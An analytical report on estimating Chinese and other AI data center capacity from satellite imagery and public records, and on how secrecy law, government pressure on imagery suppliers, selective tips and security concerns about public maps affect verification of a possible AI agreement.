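Huawei's data center in Horinger is a good test of what outsiders can learn under these laws. Epoch AI published a full report on it on November 6, 2026. Cottier and Bye (2026) set out the main steps in a condensed version, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*.

Cottier and Bye started with high-resolution images of the campus's three zones. The buildings in all three look almost identical, but those in the North zone have few cooling towers. They concluded that the North zone was unlikely to contain powerful AI chips and left it out. Four buildings in the other zones have dense cooling equipment, and they used the cooling model to estimate the buildings' combined capacity at 286 megawatts of IT power.

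Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that the site's substation can supply about 304 megawatts and its backup generators about 230, so 286 megawatts is a reasonable estimate of what the buildings could use.

Other details in the images show which buildings are running. A satellite records different colors at slightly different moments, so a moving fan leaves colored "ghosts" in the picture. Analysts saw these ghosts at three buildings, and water vapor above cooling towers at one of the three. They saw neither sign at the fourth.

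Epoch AI then reduced the power figure, because Chinese sources report that only about 76 percent of the racks in the Horinger area are in use:

286 MW × 0.76 ≈ 217 MW

This almost exactly matches the 216 megawatts that Epoch AI expects once all four buildings are running. The three already running account for 170 megawatts.

To estimate the number of chips, Cottier and Bye looked at which models Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened. They calculated that the three buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Huawei's disclosures suggest that a 910C has about 0.76 times the performance of an H100, so the 910Cs alone provide about 80,000 H100-equivalents. The total for both models is 81,000, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. As a check, they found that the site would have used about 11 percent of all 910Cs sold, which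 seems plausible for one of Huawei's main sites.

| Question | Evidence from images | Evidence from Chinese disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Is it an AI site? | Dense cooling in two of the three zones | Huawei documents describing servers for large models |
| How much power could it use? | Type, size and number of cooling units | None needed |
| How full is it? | None | Reported rack occupancy |
| Which chips does it have? | None | Huawei's role and its chip specifications |
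| Is it running? | Moving fans, vapor and parked cars | A filing that the fourth building was complete |
| How will it grow? | Another building under construction | Reported room for 100,000 accelerators |

Epoch AI did use official data, as the last column shows, although Xataka says it didn't. The most valuable disclosure is that Huawei owns and equips the site, which is also the hardest to hide after years of publicity. An analyst who lacked the occupancy figure and assumed full racks would estimate about 107,000 H100-equivalents, which is still within the published interval. One who didn't know the chips were Huawei's could be much further off. If she assumed the site used power as efficiently as Colossus 2, at 845 watts per H100-equivalent, she would estimate that 170 megawatts could support about 200,000.

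Forecasts are more vulnerable to secrecy. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, when a fifth AI building opens. Images can show the building's progress, but the estimate of its computing capacity relies on a report that it can hold 100,000 accelerators and will use Huawei's next generation of chips. If Chinese sources stopped publishing such plans, analysts would have to wait for cooling units to appear on the roof before estimating a building's capacity.

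Cottier and Bye conclude that Horinger is probably one of China's largest AI data centers but has only about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2. They expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028. Epoch AI has since raised its estimate for Colossus 2, which lowers the figure to about 5.5 percent. Xataka takes the report as evidence that chips, not electricity, are holding China back. Horinger uses about 2.5 times as much power per H100-equivalent as Colossus 2, but a comparison of two sites can't show how far behind the whole country is.

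### Visits, leaks and official figures

Chinese officials still publish a lot about data centers. El Español's *China 'coloniza' Mongolia con centros de datos y tecnología punta* (2026), an on-site report from November, gives official figures for the Horinger area of 62 data center projects and about 146,000 petaflops of AI computing. A petaflop is 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's campus alone is higher, at 160,000 petaflops, so the officials most likely counted operations on 16-bit numbers, which AI chips perform at about half the 8-bit rate. On that basis, Huawei's campus would have about 80,000 petaflops, or 55 percent of the area's total. A treaty would need to specify the number format to avoid this confusion.

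Foreigners can still visit some sites. Antena 3's *China vrea să construiască cel mai mare centru de date din lume* relays a CNN report from Ulanqab, another city in Inner Mongolia, where reporters read company names on buildings and spoke to local people. Guards scanned construction workers' faces at the entrances. In September 2026, analysts from the research company SemiAnalysis got inside a working 5-megawatt hall at a campus built by the Chinese company Envision. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus* reports that the campus should reach 800 megawatts by the end of 2027, but doesn't name its two customers. The owner decides what guests see, so such visits are weak evidence about sites closed to visitors.

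Insiders also still talk to reporters. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) cites people familiar with the plan.

Analysts also still use Chinese records in ways that could give officials a reason to close more of them. The *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), by the US intelligence company Strider, examined 856 organizations involved in building China's AI data centers and found that at least 88 had ties to the Chinese military, the defense industry or organizations under US sanctions. These are very different kinds of ties, and the total doesn't show how many of the data centers do military work.

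### Unequal knowledge and a reciprocal agreement

With the same effort, outsiders can learn more about data centers in the United States than in China. For American sites, Epoch AI can often check images against permits, and residents and lawyers may add evidence, as they did in Memphis. CNN found no public opposition to data centers in China, where protest is risky, so outsiders get little evidence of this kind. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) notes that the largest tenant of Chinese data centers doesn't file a US annual report and that several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange. Published estimates of China's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15.

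Secrecy law explains only part of this gap. Most of the primary sources are in Chinese, but Everlyn and colleagues still mapped more than 1,000 facilities. ChinaTalk calls China's total computing capacity "unknowable for any tight ranges", mainly because of smuggling and remote rentals. Foreign cloud companies hold many of the rental records. American developers can be secretive too. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found no sign of what hardware was used for at least 40 percent of top models.

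The gap still matters for an agreement, because finding nothing is less reassuring in a country that is harder to watch. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that each country has a large undeclared data center, and that outsiders would find it 80 percent of the time in the United States but only 30 percent of the time in China. If they search both countries and find nothing, the chance of a hidden site falls to about 2 percent for the United States and 7 percent for China. To bring China's figure down to 2 percent, inspectors or intelligence agencies would have to catch about 70 percent of the sites that outsiders miss.

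Equal inspection rights would therefore not give the two sides equal confidence. American officials would probably ask for more inspections in China, which Chinese officials could call one-sided.

Arms control offers a partial remedy. In their 1972 strategic weapons agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to use deliberate concealment to obstruct each other's satellites and sensors. An AI agreement could add a promise to keep certain records public, such as the owner, power capacity and completion date of every large data center. If a party withdrew those records, the other side could treat this as a breach. Without such a promise, a missing record might only mean that a local official was being careful.

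The agreement would also have to make it lawful for people in China to discuss those records with foreigners. An analyst abroad might routinely ask a Chinese colleague to check a rack occupancy figure, but the colleague could risk prison by answering, and anyone who considers the exchange espionage has a legal duty to report it. In the Mintz case, the American firm paid a fine, while its five Chinese employees spent about two years in detention.

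## State money, imagery suppliers and planted information

China relies mainly on secrecy law to limit what outsiders can learn. Western governments seldom prosecute people for using public sources, but they can still influence non-state analysts. They pay for some of the research, they are major customers of the companies that sell satellite images, and their intelligence agencies sometimes tell analysts where to look. A group can be free of one kind of influence and still be exposed to another. Epoch AI, for example, gets most of its money from private donors, but the US government can ask the companies that supply Epoch's satellite images to withhold them.

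### What counts as intelligence laundering

Intelligence laundering differs from several more ordinary practices because it hides a government's role in a seemingly independent group's findings.

| Practice | What the government supplies | What readers learn about the origin |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence laundering | Findings or documents | An independent group claims to have found them |
| Leak to a reporter | Findings or documents | They came from unnamed officials |
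| Official declassification | Findings it publishes itself | They came from the government |
| Acknowledged funding | Money | The analysts name their funder and gather their own evidence |
| Tip | A place or subject to look at | Often nothing, though the analysts' own evidence is open to checking |

The origin of a claim can also get lost when news outlets repeat it. In 2010, the nuclear analyst David Albright told the *Washington Post* that secret briefings for UN Security Council members had drawn on Shahram Amiri, an Iranian scientist who had gone to the United States. Global Issues' *Amiri Told CIA Iran Has No Nuclear Bomb Programme* (2010), which is critical of the coverage, notes that Albright said he had been briefed on the intelligence that week and that a US official confirmed his account. Albright disclosed the briefing, so this wasn't laundering, but another news organization then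 repeated the claim as his. A reader could easily have taken Albright and the official for two independent sources.

### Shutter control and government contracts

A company that operates an imaging satellite from the United States needs a license from the Commerce Department. Under rules adopted in 2020, the department can order some licensees to temporarily stop collecting or selling images of an area for national security or foreign policy reasons. This power is known as shutter control, and the rules call such an order a "limited-operations directive". The rules exempt satellites whose images are no better than those sold abroad, since an adversary could buy the foreign images instead.

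The US government has usually restricted commercial satellite images by means other than shutter control. Industry sources told Breaking Defense (2025) that the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs US spy satellites, had never used shutter control to block foreign sales. In October 2001, the government bought exclusive rights to the sharpest commercial images of Afghanistan for about $1.9 million a month. A 1996 law kept American companies from selling images of Israel sharper than those available elsewhere, which for years meant a limit of two meters. At that resolution, a cooling fan 5.5 meters wide would be less than three pixels across. Regulators relaxed the limit to 40 centimeters in 2020.

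Government contracts give officials another kind of influence. In 2022, the NRO signed ten-year contracts worth up to $3.24 billion with Maxar, now called Vantor, and about $1 billion with BlackSky. Maxar's *Press releases* also describe a 2025 contract with the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) for software that identifies aircraft, ships and vehicles.

Planet Labs, the other main American supplier, also has several government customers. Asianet Newsable's *Planet Labs CEO Says Geopolitical Shifts, AI Are Reshaping Space Business* quotes the company's chief executive saying that defense is driving "the biggest boom right now". Japan has agreed to buy satellites from Planet, and Germany is financing a separate fleet. In November 2026, Planet announced a larger contract with an unnamed European defense and intelligence customer. These contracts could make Planet less dependent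 on the US government, but they also give more governments a reason to expect favors.

### Ukraine in March 2025

In the best-known cutoff before 2026, the US government decided to block Ukrainian access to Maxar satellite imagery, but it did not use shutter control. DW (2025) reported on March 7, 2025 that Maxar had confirmed the cutoff, though the headline, "US company Maxar blocks Ukrainian access to satellite imagery", attributed the block to the company. According to Euromaidan Press' *Maxar confirms US government blocked Ukrainian access to satellite data* (2025), the NGA said it had suspended the accounts under the administration's directive on support to Ukraine.

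The accounts belonged to a US program called Global Enhanced GEOINT Delivery, which shares commercial images with more than 55 partner countries. Breaking Defense reported that Ukraine could still buy images directly from the companies. According to Euromaidan Press' *Vital Maxar satellite imagery restores critical access to Ukraine* (2025), access returned on March 12, a day after talks in which the United States lifted its restrictions on military aid.

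Epoch AI buys its own images, so a similar suspension wouldn't affect it directly. A treaty authority that got free images through one member's program could lose them in a dispute with that member.

### The Iran war in 2026

The restrictions during the war with Iran affected paying customers. Soon after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, Planet began delaying new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones by four days. On March 9, it extended the delay to two weeks and added all of Iran. The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war* quotes the company as saying that the change was "not the result of a directive or requirement from any government", though it had consulted experts in government. Newswav's *Satellite imagery restricted amid Iran conflict, report says*, relaying an *Economist* article,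 reports that the Trump administration had privately pressed satellite companies to limit sensitive images.

By April 4, Planet had told customers that the US government had asked all imagery providers to withhold pictures of the region indefinitely, as Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters. Planet's email, quoted by The Free Press Journal, said the government wanted providers to do this "voluntarily". Planet agreed, backdated the policy to March 9 and began releasing images case by case. Kurdistan24's *Planet Labs Halts High-Resolution Middle East Imagery Amid Ongoing Conflict* (2026) points out that US law allows restrictions on such companies. The government is both Planet's regulator and its customer, so refusing would have been risky even without a formal order.

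Vantor also restricted images, but said it was following its own policy. It told Gohd, in *It probably will start a precedent*, that no specific US request had prompted its controls. The Spokesman-Review reports that Vantor's delays did not apply to the free images it gives journalists, but that it never gives them images of US or allied forces.

The restrictions changed several times. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in early July that Planet had restored its Middle East images. The United States resumed its attacks on July 7. By late November, Planet's limits, made at Washington's request, also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon, according to Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026). Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Key providers of satellite images have begun to restrict imagery of Gaza* (2023) records that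 companies had already limited images of Gaza in November 2023.

Officials reasonably feared that Iran would use the pictures to attack American troops, but Iran had other suppliers. Durva More reports in *Nvidia chips trained Chinese satellite AI linked to Iran's attacks* that in May 2026 the State Department sanctioned four suppliers, including the Chinese company Chang Guang, over images that the department said had enabled Iranian strikes. Leaked documents also indicate that Iran's Revolutionary Guards bought a satellite from Chang Guang's network in 2024.

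Withholding American images could still have made Iran's information slower or less precise. In Hunterbrook's *EU Restricts Public Access to Satellite Imagery Over Red Sea*, a former US Army officer similarly argues that an earlier restriction on European images could make it harder for Yemen's Houthi forces to find targets, even if it did not stop them.

Officials may also have wanted to avoid embarrassment. Early images showed strikes on civilian targets and more damage to US bases than the administration had admitted, according to a *New York Times* video summarized in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026). Either motive would lead officials to withhold the same images, so the restrictions don't show which mattered more. Bellingcat's head of research told GIJN that a two-week delay slowed independent checks on cases such as the missile strike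 that hit a school in Minab.

### Free images from public satellites

Some newsrooms turned to Copernicus, the European Union's Earth observation program, which includes the Sentinel satellites. Internazionale's *Se si spengono i satelliti* (2026) says careful analysis of its coarser images can sometimes produce results comparable to those from commercial images. It cites researchers at Oregon State University who used Sentinel-1 radar data to estimate earthquake damage in Venezuela.

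These images also depend on governments. On May 26, US officials asked the EU to delay Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 images of the Gulf, according to Al Arabiya's *EU grants US request to delay satellite images' release* (2026). The EU Council agreed on July 13, and the decision sets the delay at 24 hours (Diario Oficial de la Unión Europea, 2026). In October, Williams's *EU Satellite Imagery Delayed Over Gaza and Parts of West Bank* (2026) found that images of those areas also seemed to arrive a day late.

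A 24-hour delay hardly matters for data centers, which usually take at least 18 months to build, but an indefinite block on sharp images would matter much more. Planet's restricted zone covered the Gulf states, including the United Arab Emirates, where FAS had checked Khazna's construction claims and where OpenAI and its partners are planning one of the world's largest AI campuses. With only Sentinel-2 images, analysts could still follow construction there but not estimate capacity.

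The US government could make the same request about domestic data centers, which its lawyers already describe as a national security matter. Researchers could still try European companies such as Airbus, which sells 30-centimeter resolution images. China has its own satellites, so such a request would mostly keep the public from seeing the sites.

Future requests may be harder to refuse. NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) reports that the House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate commercial satellite imaging, especially by companies that regularly supply the government.

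### Natanz and the source nobody has established

The most disputed tip in open-source nuclear research concerns Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. On August 14, 2002, a spokesman for the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, told a press conference in Washington that two "top secret" nuclear sites were under construction, at Natanz and Arak. He said front companies were buying material and equipment for them (Gerami and Goldschmidt, 2012).

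The council correctly located Natanz but wrongly described it as a plant for making reactor fuel. In December, the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), a Washington research group that Albright directs, published commercial satellite images of the site and concluded that it most likely held gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Arms Control Wonk (2006), a nuclear policy blog, credits ISIS with first identifying the plant publicly. International inspectors visited in February 2003 and confirmed that Iran was building a centrifuge plant.

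It is still unclear where the council got its information. The council credits its own sources inside Iran. The Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran* says it is "widely believed" that Israeli intelligence supplied the evidence. Arms Control Wonk argues that the council was passing on secondhand information. In a later post, Arms Control Wonk (2007) cites a December 2002 report by the journalist Mark Hibbs that US intelligence already had suspicions based on satellite images and procurement data. A government could therefore have supplied the tip, but neither those suspicions nor the widespread belief about Israel shows that one did.

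If Israel or the United States did supply the information about Natanz, this was a case of intelligence laundering, though the information was largely true. Hiding the source would still have misled people, because they would have trusted the council more for a discovery that others had made. In 2015, the council announced another secret enrichment site, near Tehran. One of its photographs, supposedly of a door at the site, turned out to come from the website of a company that makes safes.

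### Who pays the analysts

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) acknowledges that it receives state funding. The Australian government founded it in 2001, and the defense department still provides its core funding. The US State Department has also paid for some of its research on China. In 2020, ASPI used satellite images to map more than 380 suspected detention sites in Xinjiang. Chinese officials rejected the findings and pointed to ASPI's funders.

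One way to test whether funding shaped the findings is to see whether other groups reached the same conclusion. That year, *BuzzFeed News* identified more than 260 fortified compounds in Xinjiang, starting with places that the Chinese map service Baidu had blanked out. The two projects counted different kinds of buildings, but both found a large network of detention sites. The projects were not entirely independent, though, because the US government-funded Open Technology Fund had supported BuzzFeed's work. Leaked Chinese police files, which included photographs from inside the camps, provided stronger confirmation in 2022.

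There is better evidence that money affects which subjects analysts choose. In December 2024, the French news site *Mediapart* and its partners reported that the US government had provided about half the funding of the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists. Some grants were for work on particular countries, including Russia and Venezuela, and OCCRP could not use US money to investigate American affairs. OCCRP said its donors had no influence over its reporting. Even if every article was accurate, the grants would have produced more reporting on US rivals than on the United States.

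The 2025 aid cuts showed how much of this work depended on American money. After the Trump administration froze foreign aid that January, OCCRP laid off about a fifth of its staff, and ASPI reportedly suspended some of its China research. Yale University's Humanitarian Research Lab, which had used satellite images and Russian records to trace Ukrainian children taken to Russia, lost its State Department funding. The department paid for a short extension only so that the lab could hand its evidence to Europol, the EU's police agency. These cases show that a funder can end research on a subject by withdrawing its money, though none of them suggests that the grants had changed the groups' findings.

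Groups that track AI depend more on private donors. Epoch AI's largest funder has been Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving also gave $55 million to start CSET, the Georgetown center that studied Chinese military chip purchases. If it stopped funding work on AI, several groups could shrink at once, as happened after the aid cuts.

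Private money creates conflicts of interest too. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, so he could gain if watchers overlooked the company's data centers. There is no sign that Epoch AI has done so, and its catalog includes the New Carlisle site that Amazon built for Anthropic. But OpenAI paid for Epoch AI's FrontierMath test and had access to many of the problems and solutions. In January 2025, Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open about OpenAI's role with the mathematicians who wrote problems for the test. If an AI company made a similar undisclosed payment for research on data centers, it would be hard to trust an estimate of that company's computing power.

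### When true images mislead

Many open-source analysts would reply that anyone can check their evidence, so its origin doesn't matter. The Natanz case supports this view, because ISIS could use the images to correct the council's mistake without knowing who had supplied the tip.

Documents are harder to check. In December 2009, the *Times* of London published what it said was an Iranian paper on a neutron initiator, a device that starts the chain reaction in a bomb. Common Dreams (2010) argues that the published version was an edited and retyped copy, so someone could have added material. Outsiders couldn't rule this out without the original. Porter describes a similar dispute over another set of leaked Iranian documents, which some officials at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) considered forgeries. Both accounts are by critics of the case against Iran, and other officials took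 the documents more seriously.

Real images can mislead if someone chose them for a purpose. According to Common Dreams (2012), another critical account, Albright said he had "gotten a tip" in September 2004 about explosives testing at Parchin, an Iranian military site. ISIS then published satellite images that it called "consistent" with nuclear weapons testing, and John Bolton, a senior US official, cited them as alarming evidence. But Parchin made conventional munitions, so its test buildings were also consistent with ordinary military work.

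IAEA inspectors visited Parchin twice in 2005 and found nothing relevant. But in 2011 the agency reported that the inspectors had not been to the building it now suspected. Neither the images nor the visits had settled whether nuclear work was taking place.

Selection can also turn measurement error into an apparent breach. Suppose a treaty limits data centers to 100 megawatts, and a country has 20 sites of 80 megawatts each. If 80 percent of estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, as Epoch AI expects of its own estimates, and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about four of the 20 sites will seem to break the limit.

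An intelligence agency could run the same method on all 20 sites and send an independent group only the four addresses that appeared to be in breach. The group would buy authentic images, count the fans correctly and probably get the same four results, because most of the error comes from the method, not the counting. It would then report four violations when there were none, and anyone who repeated its work on those sites would agree. If the group had measured all 20 sites and published every result, readers could have seen that measurement error alone would explain about four apparent breaches.

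## Whether public maps of data centers help attackers

Publishing a result for every site protects readers from selective tips, but it also gives potential attackers a list of sites. Such a list may make it easier to choose a target, because someone who wanted to do as much damage as possible would otherwise have to work out which of thousands of buildings matter most. Epoch AI's free catalog includes each site's owner, town and estimated computing capacity.

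How much effort a public map would save depends on the attacker. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* names China and Russia as countries that may be tempted to sabotage AI data centers. Both have their own imaging satellites, so a public map could save their analysts some time but would give them little information they couldn't find themselves.

An armed group without satellites could gain more from public maps, especially if it can strike from a distance but can't send anyone to look at the site. It might still buy satellite images or get them from a friendly government.

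A lone saboteur usually lives in the same country as the target. He can read the local news and drive past the building, so he has little use for its coordinates. A national ranking of data centers might still draw his attention to a site he would not otherwise have heard of.

### RAND's three questions

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, US agencies removed maps and other location data from their websites, often in a hurry. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency then paid for *Mapping the Risks* (2004), in which RAND, a US research organization, proposed three questions for deciding what to withhold:

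- Would the information help an attacker choose a target or plan an attack?
- Could the attacker easily get it somewhere else?
- What would the public gain in security by restricting it, and what would it lose?

RAND distinguished choosing a target from planning an attack. Attackers can find the locations of most important sites from many sources. Planning requires detailed, recent information that is rarely public, such as a building's internal layout and security routines. RAND therefore expected restrictions on ordinary location data to do little to stop attackers. It advised officials to look more closely at data that could help with planning or reveal little-known vulnerabilities.

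To test this, RAND identified 465 federal programs and offices that published location data. It picked 629 of their datasets that seemed likely to contain sensitive details. Fewer than 6 percent, or at most 37, looked useful to an attacker. Fewer than 1 percent, or at most six, were both useful and hard to find elsewhere. None contained anything essential to an attacker. RAND also looked at more than 300 sources outside the federal government and found that companies, universities, states and private citizens often published the same information or better.

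*Government Web Secrecy Doesn't Provide Security* (Moulton, 2004) overstates the study's findings by treating them as proof that the removals had been unnecessary. Agencies had already withdrawn or password-protected the few datasets that were both useful and unique, and RAND did not say they should put them back. RAND also said it could not rule out that federal data gave attackers some special benefit.

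RAND was writing in 2004, before Google Maps existed, and free satellite images have since made locations even easier to find. *Satellite data center webinar transcript* (2026) records a February 2026 webinar that showed viewers how to follow data centers from a home computer with Sentinel-2 satellite images, which are updated every five days. This easy access weakens the case for hiding a site's location.

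However, RAND left out the mosaic effect, which matters for a catalog that combines permits, images and company statements in one entry. RAND's percentages therefore can't show that Epoch AI's map is harmless, although RAND's three questions still apply to it.

### The Gulf strikes and Iran's threats

Amazon said on March 2, 2026, that drones had "directly struck" two of its data centers in the United Arab Emirates, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). A drone that landed nearby damaged a third data center, in Bahrain. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the attacks forced the sites offline and caused outages. Amazon expected a "prolonged" recovery because of the physical damage, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

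There is no public evidence that Iran used a public map to choose or find these sites. Iranian state media said the Bahrain site was targeted for its support of the US military, according to Torre News' *Amazon's Bahrain data center targeted by Iran for support of U.S. military* (2026). Amazon had publicly announced its cloud services in both countries years earlier. It launched them in Bahrain in 2019 and in the UAE in 2022, so the damaged buildings may well be too old for Epoch AI's catalog, which mostly covers sites that opened in 2024 or later. Iran also had access to Chinese satellite images.

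In April, Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened the Stargate campus that OpenAI and its partners are building in Abu Dhabi. Their video starts with a Google Maps view of what looks like empty desert, then switches to a simulated night-vision view of the campus, according to Republic World's *'Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google'*. The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026) calls the second part night-vision footage and doesn't describe it as simulated.

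The video is the closest thing to evidence that public mapping played a part, but it used Google Maps to show that the site was missing from it. Google's image may have been older than the buildings. The campus was also publicly known. w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026) notes that the partners launched the project in May 2025, and The Caspian Post's *Iran Threatens to Target OpenAI’s Stargate Data Center in Abu Dhabi* includes a construction photograph from that October, credited to G42, one of the partners.

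Small Wars Journal's *Iran’s Stargate Threat* (2026) took Iran's threat to destroy the Stargate AI data center in Abu Dhabi seriously because Iran had already hit commercial data centers. As of April 6, the campus had not been attacked, according to OECD's *Iran Threatens Destruction of Stargate AI Data Center in Abu Dhabi* (2026). Cook's *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (2026) reported that in late November a senior Iranian official, Mohsen Rezaei, threatened US-linked data centers across the Middle East if the United States ordered new strikes.

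The lack of evidence that attackers use public maps isn't conclusive, because armed forces seldom explain how they chose a target and looking at a free map leaves little trace. An attack that hit the wrong building because of a mistake also found in a public map would be better evidence.

### Violence by opponents in the United States

The best-documented recent violence by American opponents of data centers targeted people. In April 2026, someone fired about 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Broadband Breakfast's *Political Battle Over Data Centers Turns Violent in Indianapolis* (2026) reports that Gibson had voted five days earlier to allow a data center in his part of the city. His vote was public, and a map of data centers would not have shown where he lived. Semafor's *Data-center proponents targeted by shooter*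 (2026) reports that the police called the shooting isolated.

Days later, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and tried to break into the company's headquarters. KPBS's *El Centro resident arrested for allegedly making online threats* (2026) recounts the attack in reporting on a California man accused of threatening a local developer in a Facebook group. There is no sign that a public map played a part in any of these cases.

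In 2021, a Texas man pleaded guilty to planning to blow up an Amazon data center in Virginia and received a ten-year prison sentence. He had chosen his target more than four years before Epoch AI published its catalog of data centers, so he didn't need it to pick a site, though a better map might still have helped him.

Efforts to prevent violence can also harm peaceful opponents. Philadelphia police have searched social media for posts against AI data centers, according to a document described in *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026).

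### Town, position and equipment labels

RAND's questions give different answers for different parts of a map.

| Detail | Use to an attacker | Available elsewhere? | Loss if withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence and town | Some help in choosing a target | Nearly always for large US sites | Residents and inspectors may not learn of the site |
| Exact position | Most help to a distant group without satellites | Usually in the US, less reliably abroad | Others can't easily find the right building and check it |
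| Equipment labels | Possibly some help in planning | The image usually is, but the interpretation may not be | Others can't see what the analysts counted |

The case for hiding a site's existence or town is very weak. Companies announce most large projects, and local officials hold public hearings on many of them. Without site names and towns, nobody could compare a public catalog with a treaty's list of declared data centers.

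Exact locations are also widely available in the United States. Cleanview, for example, includes coordinates in its database when it has accurate ones. But UnGovr's tracker and GDELT Cloud's *AI data centers* both rely on Epoch AI's catalog, so counting all three as separate sources would make the information seem less sensitive than it is.

A publisher therefore needs to check whether a detail is available elsewhere before releasing it. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026) lets anyone download and redistribute its data, so removing an entry later would not remove copies already made.

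Equipment labels need the most care because they come closest to the planning information that RAND found scarce. A lone saboteur, unlike a trained analyst, may not be able to interpret an unlabeled image. Still, the labels cover only equipment visible from outside, not a building's internal layout or security routines. Epoch AI's methodology also explains how to recognize the main types of equipment, and it doesn't mention withholding any details for security reasons.

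The public benefits are real but hard to quantify. RAND found a useful precedent in the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database of dangerous chemicals at industrial sites. Public access had helped communities prepare for accidents and led companies to use and release fewer of those chemicals. RAND judged the database of little use to attackers, partly because they could get similar information elsewhere.

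Data center maps similarly let residents find out what a company is building near them and let regulators compare its equipment with its permits. They also let researchers check claims they would otherwise have to take on trust. FAS warns against relying on permits and company statements alone, and Khazna's premature claim about its steel structures in Ajman shows why.

### What delay, blurring and missing labels would cost

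RAND suggested making data less sensitive without withdrawing them, for example by publishing them later, making them less precise or leaving out some details. Each of these changes would also make a map less useful for checking compliance with an AI agreement.

Delaying publication does little to protect a data center that will stand in the same place for decades. It might hide when the site opens, but that date matters for verification. If analysts held back their findings for six months, a new site with 100,000 H100 chips could finish a forbidden run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations before anyone outside learned that it was operating.

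Publishing less precise locations would inconvenience honest researchers but barely hinder a determined attacker. If Epoch AI rounded its coordinates to the nearest tenth of a degree, a site near Memphis could be anywhere in an area of about 100 square kilometers. At $15 per square kilometer, ignoring any minimum order, an image of the whole area would cost $1,500, compared with $30 for a campus of two square kilometers. But an attacker could probably spot a very large campus in free images, as Epoch AI did when it found Amazon's buildings in a Mississippi county almost 20 times the size of that 100-square-kilometer area.

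Rounding the coordinates would hide small sites better than large ones, but outsiders already struggle to check small sites. In a business park with several data centers, readers might not know which building an estimate referred to, and could count the estimate toward the wrong company's total.

Omitting labels from pictures of data centers would make mistakes harder to catch. When Epoch AI misidentified the type of coolers at Microsoft's Fairwater site, its estimate was about four times too high. An engineer looking at a labeled picture could have pointed out the error. Given only the total, she might have noticed that it was too high for the building but not known why.

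A sensible compromise is to label only the equipment that analysts counted, since other labels add nothing to the estimate. Publishers could also put the number and size of the units in a table and show the marked images only to approved reviewers. RAND describes a precedent in which the Environmental Protection Agency kept its worst-case studies of chemical accidents in public reading rooms instead of posting them online. For an AI agreement, the hard part would be choosing the reviewers. A Chinese analyst would be a valuable independent check on estimates of American sites, but US officials might be especially reluctant to approve one.

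Stronger restrictions make more sense during a war. If an armed group is attacking data centers in a region and can't easily get images of its own, withholding the exact locations of lesser-known sites there could save lives. Publishers could still give the town and the estimated capacity, and share the rest with inspectors.

For now, publishers in the United States mostly decide what to publish without government guidance. RAND recommended that federal agencies help private organizations recognize sensitive data. But data centers lacked the official critical-infrastructure status that would trigger federal coordination on security, according to the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026).

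Owners can also protect data centers without hiding them. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the UAE is replacing its planned ten-square-mile campus near Abu Dhabi with a network of smaller, hardened sites. Each strike would then destroy less, even if the attacker had a perfect map. But analysts would have more sites to find and measure, and they may see less of the equipment from above if buildings are smaller or heavily protected. If other countries did the same, the new designs could hinder open-source monitoring more than any restriction on maps would.

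## Professional standards for open-source investigators

No regulator tells research groups how much of a data center to show on a public map, but they can borrow rules that human rights investigators and nuclear analysts have developed for similar decisions. The most detailed are in the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), which the UN human rights office (OHCHR) wrote with the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley. It is mainly for investigators whose findings may end up in court.

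Nuclear analysts have had less to guide them. The Stanley Center's *The Gray Spectrum* (2020) reports on a workshop about the ethical dilemmas they face and reprints two codes of ethics as possible models, one from the Society of Professional Journalists and one for mapping professionals.

### What the codes require

The Berkeley Protocol's definition of open sources excludes paid databases restricted to certain groups, such as the police. Investigators should collect only the information a stated purpose requires and avoid getting it by misrepresentation. An analyst may save a chip smuggler's public listing, for example, but shouldn't pose as a buyer to get the seller's stock list.

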